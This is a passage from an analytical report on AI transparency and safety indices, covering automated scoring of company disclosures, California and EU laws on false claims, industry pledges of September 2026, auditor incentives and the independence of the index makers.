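| The model | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Distribution and use | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Total | 13 | 8 |

The agent did best on subjects such as usage policies, where a company's information is scattered across many web pages. It did worst on data and computing power. Wan and colleagues think this is because the relevant facts are usually in a few long documents that have to be read closely. Companies also disclose least about these subjects, so an agent can't yet replace a person where a careful search matters most.

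The agent read only what companies had published about themselves. That makes sense for awarding points, but it means the agent could confirm only that a company had made a claim, not that the claim was true. An agent that looks for false claims should also search court records, news reports, suppliers' websites and old versions of the company's pages.

Agents could also check whether a company's figures are consistent. For example, Writer's 2024 report listed half the chip-hours implied by its number of chips and days of training. This calculation takes a few seconds, and an agent could run hundreds like it on every report before the scorers start work.

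A person would still have to review the results, because the FMTI's agent often returned material that only looked relevant, and a false accusation does more harm than an irrelevant web page. An agent that wrongly flagged 2% of 1,300 answers would produce 26 false accusations against companies.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to analyse information that is too sensitive for a company to hand over. For example, an agent could read the training logs on the company's own computers and report to the auditor only whether the total was within 5% of the published figure. The auditor would have to control the agent, which should preferably be built on another developer's model. The auditor would also need some way to tell whether the logs were complete, because a company that chose which logs the agent saw could still deceive it.

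### Which false claims the law reaches

None of the main AI laws makes lying to an index an offence in itself, but some cover the same subjects. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, such as the risk of an incident that kills more than 50 people. It also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, a legal information page. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A vaguely worded framework makes that defence easier, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

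In September 2026, California also passed AB 1405 to regulate auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. Auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the rules, and the state can remove from the register any auditor who breaks them. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. The law therefore covers false claims by auditors, but its main duties don't fall on the developers they audit.

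The governor signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law. An earlier analysis for the California Assembly described two sets of standards in the bill, one for minimum legal compliance and a stricter one for companies that go well beyond it. A comment by the regulatory news service MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards future auditing requirements. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028. Those audits could test whether a developer follows its safety policies, but an index could use the results only if enough of them became public.

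The European Commission has the widest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself or through independent experts. It can fine a company, including for misleading answers to its requests, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wan and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date when penalties became possible. They also note that the Act requires little disclosure to the public. The main exception is a summary of a model's training data. The FMTI team matched its 2025 questions to the EU's template for this summary, so once companies publish their summaries, anyone will be able to compare them with the answers to those questions.

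| Invented claim | Rule most likely to reach it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no serious risk that the model could help someone make a biological weapon" | SB 53 | Covers only developers of the largest models |
| "We followed our audit procedures in full" (by an auditor) | AB 1405 | Starts in 2029 |
| "We trained the model on no customer data" | The EU's training-data summary | Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
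| "The final training run took 6 × 10²³ operations" | The EU's technical documentation | Goes to regulators, and many open models are exempt |
| "Our data workers earn at least $20 an hour" | Ordinary law against deceptive advertising | The company has to use the claim to sell something |

IBM's answers illustrate the gaps in these laws. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Granite model that IBM gave detailed figures for used less than a hundredth of that. IBM is probably also exempt from the EU's rules on technical documentation, because Granite is small and its weights are free. If IBM's figures for energy or cost were false, a customer would probably have to rely on ordinary advertising or contract law. An index therefore needs its own checks and penalties, especially for smaller developers.

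### Pledges of September 2026

Companies have also voluntarily promised to give outsiders access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

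On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press calls it an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, four of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, didn't sign.

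President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, October 2026). An appointment isn't an audit, so an index shouldn't give credit for either pledge until an outsider has published findings.

Embedded evaluators could see far more than an auditor who visits once a year. For example, they could watch a company decide whether to release a model instead of reading its account afterwards. But they could come to depend on the goodwill of people they work with every day. Before an index gives a company credit for embedded evaluators, its scorers should check whether the evaluators can choose what to examine, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can publish a bad finding without its permission.

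### Who pays the auditor

Auditors have a reason to please a company that chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

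The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether payment, assignment or repeat measurements mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure again than a company's safety practices. The experiment is still good evidence that the usual arrangement can produce false reports and that better incentives can reduce them. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign their auditors and repeat some of the audit work.

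Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that inspects the auditors. They call for urgent research into other ways to pay for audits.

California's law is weaker on this point. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company only while they take part in its audit, so an auditor can start job talks with the company days after finishing a favourable report. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, an earlier draft also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, but legislators removed both rules. The final law instead forbids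 an audit if the auditor has a relationship that could reasonably be expected to affect its independence. That could still exclude a recent employee, but someone has to judge each case.

The right to publish may matter even more than payment. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can now strongly influence when outsiders assess their private information, what the assessment covers and what becomes public. Suppose a company commissions five assessments and publishes only the two that went well. Each report might be honest, but readers would get a false impression. Companies should therefore have to announce an audit before it starts. Auditors could leave trade secrets out of the public version, but they would have to include conclusions that the company dislikes.

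The survey for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index asks companies about each outside evaluator's financial ties to them, role in their governance and dependence on their business. The institute can then credit a company for inviting outsiders to test its models and separately judge how independent those evaluators were. The survey should also ask who decided what the evaluators could publish.

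### The independence of index makers

Companies don't pay for their scores on either index, but both publishers have other interests that could influence their work. The Stanford centre that houses the FMTI has partnerships with several companies that the index scores, including Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it didn't affect the results. The scores don't suggest favouritism, since Google came only fifth and IBM would have come first even on a much stricter reading of its answers. One of the index's researchers also co-founded Together AI, which runs open models for customers and could benefit if an index favoured open developers.

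There is no sign that the FMTI researcher who joined Google in October 2025 favoured the company. A colleague independently reviewed his work, and Google's final score was six points lower than in 2024. But the disclosure gives only his start date. Under the California rule for auditors, the important date would be when he and Google first discussed the job. That date matters here because companies were contesting their scores in August and September. Index teams should ask members to report such talks as soon as they begin, and to stop scoring the company involved.

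The Future of Life Institute's main conflict of interest is that it campaigns to ban superintelligence and grades companies partly on their plans for it. A company with a low grade can dismiss the result as politics, though the institute's supporters will see its advocacy as expertise. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of the seven founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. She doesn't profit from low grades, but they could help her cause. The institute should publish each reviewer's campaigning roles and any financial ties beside the grades.

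Donors can create conflicts of interest too. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI. xAI's failing grade suggests that the gift did not earn it lenient treatment, but the index itself should disclose the gift. It should also disclose outside suppliers' ties to the companies it grades. The FMTI team lists Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, as one of its contacts at xAI. The institute uses the center's benchmarks to help grade xAI, although it also uses benchmarks from Stanford and other groups, which reduces the influence of any one supplier.

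These overlaps are hard to avoid because few people have the necessary expertise, and if index makers excluded everyone with a connection to the field, they would have to rely on people who know little about it. A lead researcher on the FMTI helped write the EU's code of practice for AI developers. That researcher and one of the institute's reviewers are also co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

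An index team can test for bias by asking outsiders to rescore a random sample of answers without seeing the original scores. The FMTI's own scorers disagreed on about 11 answers in 100. If outsiders disagreed with the published scores equally often, unbiased scorers should have been too generous in about half of these cases and too strict in the rest. If they had been too generous to one company in ten cases out of eleven, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce a result at least that favourable to the company less than 1% of the time.
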